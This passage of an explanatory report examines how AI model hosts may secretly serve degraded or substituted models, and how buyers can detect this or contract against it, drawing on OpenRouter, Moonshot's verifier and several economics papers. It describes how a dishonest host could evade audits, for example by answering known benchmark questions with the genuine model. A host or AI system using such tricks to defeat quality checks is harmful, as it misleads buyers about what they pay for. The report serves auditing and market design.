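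These are OpenRouter's own before-and-after figures, and they do not include the change in the average price paid. A valid tool call can still be wrong, such as a correctly formatted refund to the wrong customer. Buyers who ask for the cheapest host bypass the quality check.

### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tests whether other hosts run its models properly. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, adapted from Moonshot's test, sends a fixed set of prompts to a host. It then checks whether the model calls tools in the same situations as on Moonshot's own service and whether the calls have the right format.

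Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025 show why both checks matter. Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,703 on Fireworks, another host. All the calls were valid, so a check of format alone would have missed that the model called tools 13% less often on Fireworks. The number of calls on Moonshot's faster service differed from that on its standard one by only about 1%.

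A broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, came out with the Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six tests:

- whether the host enforces the right settings
- reading text in images
- answering questions about images
- competition mathematics, which requires long answers
- tool calls
- fixing software

Moonshot found that differences between its own service and other hosts were "widespread" and traced many unusual benchmark results to wrong settings for how randomly the model chooses words. The announcement gives no figures for individual hosts. Moonshot also competes with these hosts for customers, so independent tests would be more convincing.

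Moonshot promised a public leaderboard to encourage hosts to improve, but its announcement has no before-and-after results to show whether publishing scores works. There is some evidence that testing leads to repairs. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used the original verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular program for running models. The article recommends versions of the model with corrected templates for formatting conversations. Oliva says that hosts often fix problems quickly once OpenRouter points them out. But hosts' results for gpt-oss-120b converged within a month of its release, so some improvement would probably happen without public scores.

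### A cheaper model under the same name

A host can also lower quality on purpose. It can quantize the model, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computing time, or it can answer some requests with a smaller model. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) that the customer cannot see which model produced an answer, so a host that charges for an expensive model can profit by running a cheap one.

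Routing by price gives hosts more reason to compress their models secretly. Suppose three hosts each charge $1 and receive a third of the requests. If one secretly compresses its model and cuts its price to 70 cents, the 1/price² formula raises its share to 51%.

Compression is not always harmful or secret. Oliva found that quantization alone had no measurable effect on tool calls, and reports that a host using 4-bit numbers did better than some using 8-bit ones. Faulty software for reading the model's output more often caused bad tool calls. However, Moonshot includes long mathematics problems in its tests partly because they can reveal damage from quantization that short tests miss. OpenRouter lets buyers filter hosts by number format, but this could exclude good hosts and would not catch one that lied about its format.

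It is difficult to detect a substitution from answers alone. Cai and colleagues reached this conclusion in a 2025 study, summarised by Saig and colleagues, after trying many auditing methods. Cai and colleagues suggested that hosts release statistical data about the model's output or use special hardware that can prove which model ran.

Substitution is harder to detect when a host does it only some of the time. Suppose the genuine model passes 90% of test questions and a substitute passes 80%. A buyer needs about 70 questions to catch the substitute 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest host. If the host uses the substitute for only one request in five, its average falls to 88%, and the buyer needs about 1,500 questions. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and answer those with the genuine model. Even a clear difference in quality would not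 show whether the cause was fraud or a software bug.

### A bonus for passing a check

A buyer who cannot tell which model ran can still pay for results. Suppose a host can use a better model, which costs *c*ᴴ per job and passes the buyer's check with probability *p*, or a cheaper one, which costs *c*ᴸ and passes with probability *q*. If the buyer pays a bonus *b* for each pass, the host earns at least as much with the better model when:

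*pb* − *c*ᴴ ≥ *qb* − *c*ᴸ

Rearranging gives the smallest bonus that works:

*b* = (*c*ᴴ − *c*ᴸ)/(*p* − *q*)

A flat fee on top would make no difference, because the host would receive it either way.

If the two models have the costs and success rates of agents A and B, the bonus is 25/0.4 = 62.5. This is also the job value above which A is the better choice, because a host offered this bonus weighs success against cost in the same way as a buyer whose job is worth 62.5.

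A bonus of 62.5 costs the buyer 0.9 × 62.5 = 56.25 on average, which is 16.25 more than the better model costs to run. On a job worth 100, the buyer keeps 33.75, but it would keep 35 by openly buying the cheaper model for 15. The better model is worth the bonus only if the job is worth more than about 103. The penalties that Porter and colleagues propose would recover the host's extra profit, but only from a host that could be made to pay after a failure.

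A noisy check makes the bonus more expensive because it shrinks the difference between the two models' chances of passing. The last column of the table gives the job value above which the buyer gains more from the bonus than from openly buying the cheaper model.

| Good work that passes | Bad work that passes | Smallest bonus | Average payment | Job value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 62.5 | 56.3 | 103 |
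| 90% | 20% | 89.3 | 74.1 | 148 |
| 80% | 40% | 156.3 | 118.8 | 259 |

Real models can require even larger bonuses relative to cost. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, October 2026) uses benchmark results for two older models on software repairs. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks at $27.03 each, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05. By the formula above, a host would need a bonus of about $173 per solved task to prefer Opus, for an average payment of $105. The buyer would do better to buy Sonnet openly unless a repair was worth more than about $880. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the true difference in success rates could easily be half as large, which would double the bonus.

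### Sharing the value of the work

A buyer can also pay the host a fixed share of the value of its results. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a provider that secretly chooses both a model and how many tokens to use. Each extra token raises accuracy by less than the one before. The provider uses the cheaper model until its share passes a threshold, then switches to the better one.

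Sreenivas and Larson measured how accuracy rises with tokens for several small open models, then let a simple learning program choose the model and the number of tokens. The table compares the threshold they predicted with the one the program learned on mathematics problems.

| Cheaper model, better model | Predicted share | Learned share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 41% |
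| DeepSeek R1 distilled 1.5B, 7B | 73% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, DeepSeek R1 distilled 1.5B | More than 100% | Never switched |

In the last pair, the DeepSeek model can eventually solve 75% of the problems and the Llama model 50%. But the DeepSeek model uses about 1,000 tokens before it solves any, so the provider never finds it worthwhile.

The buyer can benefit from paying enough to reach the threshold. With the two Llama models, the fitted curves imply that the buyer's best offer for the small model is a share of about 14%, which leaves the buyer with value equal to 37 percentage points of accuracy. Raising the share to 37% makes the provider switch to the large model and leaves the buyer with about 45 points.

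For most pairs, Sreenivas and Larson chose the better model's token price so that a switch would occur. The experiment therefore shows that a learning program can find the threshold, but not how often real price differences would produce such a threshold. They also assume that checking answers costs nothing.

### Checking only when it is worthwhile

Saig and colleagues study contracts meant to save money on checking. The buyer starts with a cheap check and uses the result to decide whether to pay for a better one.

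They calculated the best contract from data on 805 questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o, all old models by 2026. The cheap check was whether an answer had more than 250 characters. In the expensive check, a human judge compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer the judge preferred was worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for a long answer without further checking, sent short answers to the judge, and paid 47 cents for those the judge preferred. The provider then did best by using GPT-4o, and the buyer gained $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract without a second stage of checking.

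The calculation assumes that the provider can choose a model but cannot otherwise change its answers. A real provider could easily make them longer or shorter.

A second calculation used software repairs by six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5. The buyer ran two tests first and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for the extra tests if the first two passed. When tests were more expensive, it called for them if the first two failed, which requires fewer tests because a good model seldom fails both. When tests were very expensive, the best choice was to run only the first two.

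In theory, random checks can save even more. With agents A and B's numbers, a buyer could check one job in ten and pay 625 for each pass, which would give the host the same incentive as checking every job and paying 62.5 for each pass. Saig and colleagues show that a buyer could reduce the cost of checks to almost nothing by checking ever fewer jobs and paying ever more for each pass. But few hosts would accept that risk, and the buyer would be tempted to skip a check that might cost it 625.

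### Customers who can leave at any time

Payment for results can also fail if the customer decides when to stop. Velasevic and colleagues give the example of a customer who needs one success and leaves after getting it. The host earns one bonus whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. With agents A and B's numbers, that is the cheaper model, and raising the bonus cannot change the host's choice. This is a problem only if failures delay or harm the customer.

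A different contract, which pays only if every job passes, is the cheapest way to keep a host honest over a fixed number of pass-or-fail jobs. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the record always ends in a failure and the host is never paid, so it has no reason to use the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose paying the host a fixed sum if its record of passes and failures at the time of departure is at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one. If the better model succeeds 90% of the time and the cheaper one 50%, a pass is 1.8 times as likely under the better model, and a failure is five times as likely under the cheaper one. The host therefore needs about three passes for every failure to be paid. It is paid for three passes and one failure, because 1.8³/5 = 1.17 is above 1, but not for two passes and one failure.

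If the customer buys at most two jobs, a payment of about 95.5 is enough to make the better model worthwhile no matter when the customer leaves. The contract minimises the largest possible payment, not the average. A customer who leaves after one successful job still owes the full 95.5.

The buyer must know both success rates to use this contract. If it knows only the rate the host promised, it can instead withhold payment when the evidence against that promise becomes strong enough. The buyer can set the cutoff so that a host that keeps its promise loses payment at most 5% of the time. A more lenient cutoff makes it rarer for honest hosts to lose payment, but the buyer must offer a larger payment.

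Velasevic and colleagues also calculated a contract that would make a host prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contract would also make Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than every other Claude model on the leaderboard, although their theory does not guarantee this. None of these three studies tested a contract on a real host, and small customers may lack the bargaining power to get one. A router such as OpenRouter, which buys for many customers at once, might have more success negotiating one.

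### When repeat business is enough

A host may behave well without a bonus if cheating would drive away future customers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models AI agents that buy answers from language models and can check them before reselling them. Customers pay the same price whether or not an answer is correct, but they leave for good after a false one. The agents check their answers if they value future profits enough, but they do no checking in one-off dealings.

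The same reasoning applies to a host choosing between models with the costs and success rates of agents A and B, except that the host's incentive is future business instead of a bonus. The better model costs 25 more and raises the chance of keeping the customer by 40 percentage points, so it is worth using only if the host expects at least 62.5 in future profit from a satisfied customer.

The price must be high enough to produce that profit. The table gives the lowest such price for jobs worth 100, assuming the customer leaves after one failure and the host values future profits as much as current ones.

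| Chance that a satisfied customer has another job | Lowest price per job | Buyer's expected gain per job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49.5 | 40.5 |
| 90% | 53.2 | 36.8 |
| 80% | 61.9 | 28.1 |
| 50% | 108.8 | −18.8 |

With a 90% chance of another job, the buyer gains more than it would by paying a bonus or openly buying the cheaper model. Below about 88%, it gains more by buying the cheaper model. A router that always pushed prices down to cost would also remove the future profit that keeps hosts honest.

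Iyidogan and Ozkes predict that agents will check more carefully, and charge more, in markets where errors are expensive for many customers, such as law and medicine. Their paper is purely theoretical and assumes that customers notice every false answer. If customers notice only half of all failures, the host in the example needs to expect 125 in future profit instead of 62.5.

The threat of losing repeat business is also weak if customers return to a host that cheated them, as Erlei and Meub's GPT-5.1 buyers did when prices were low, or if a host can come back under a new name. On OpenRouter, a customer who lets the router choose may get a different host for each request, so the threat has to come from the router. OpenRouter moves a bad host to the back of the queue but restores its place once its results improve, so a host that lowers quality risks losing requests only temporarily.
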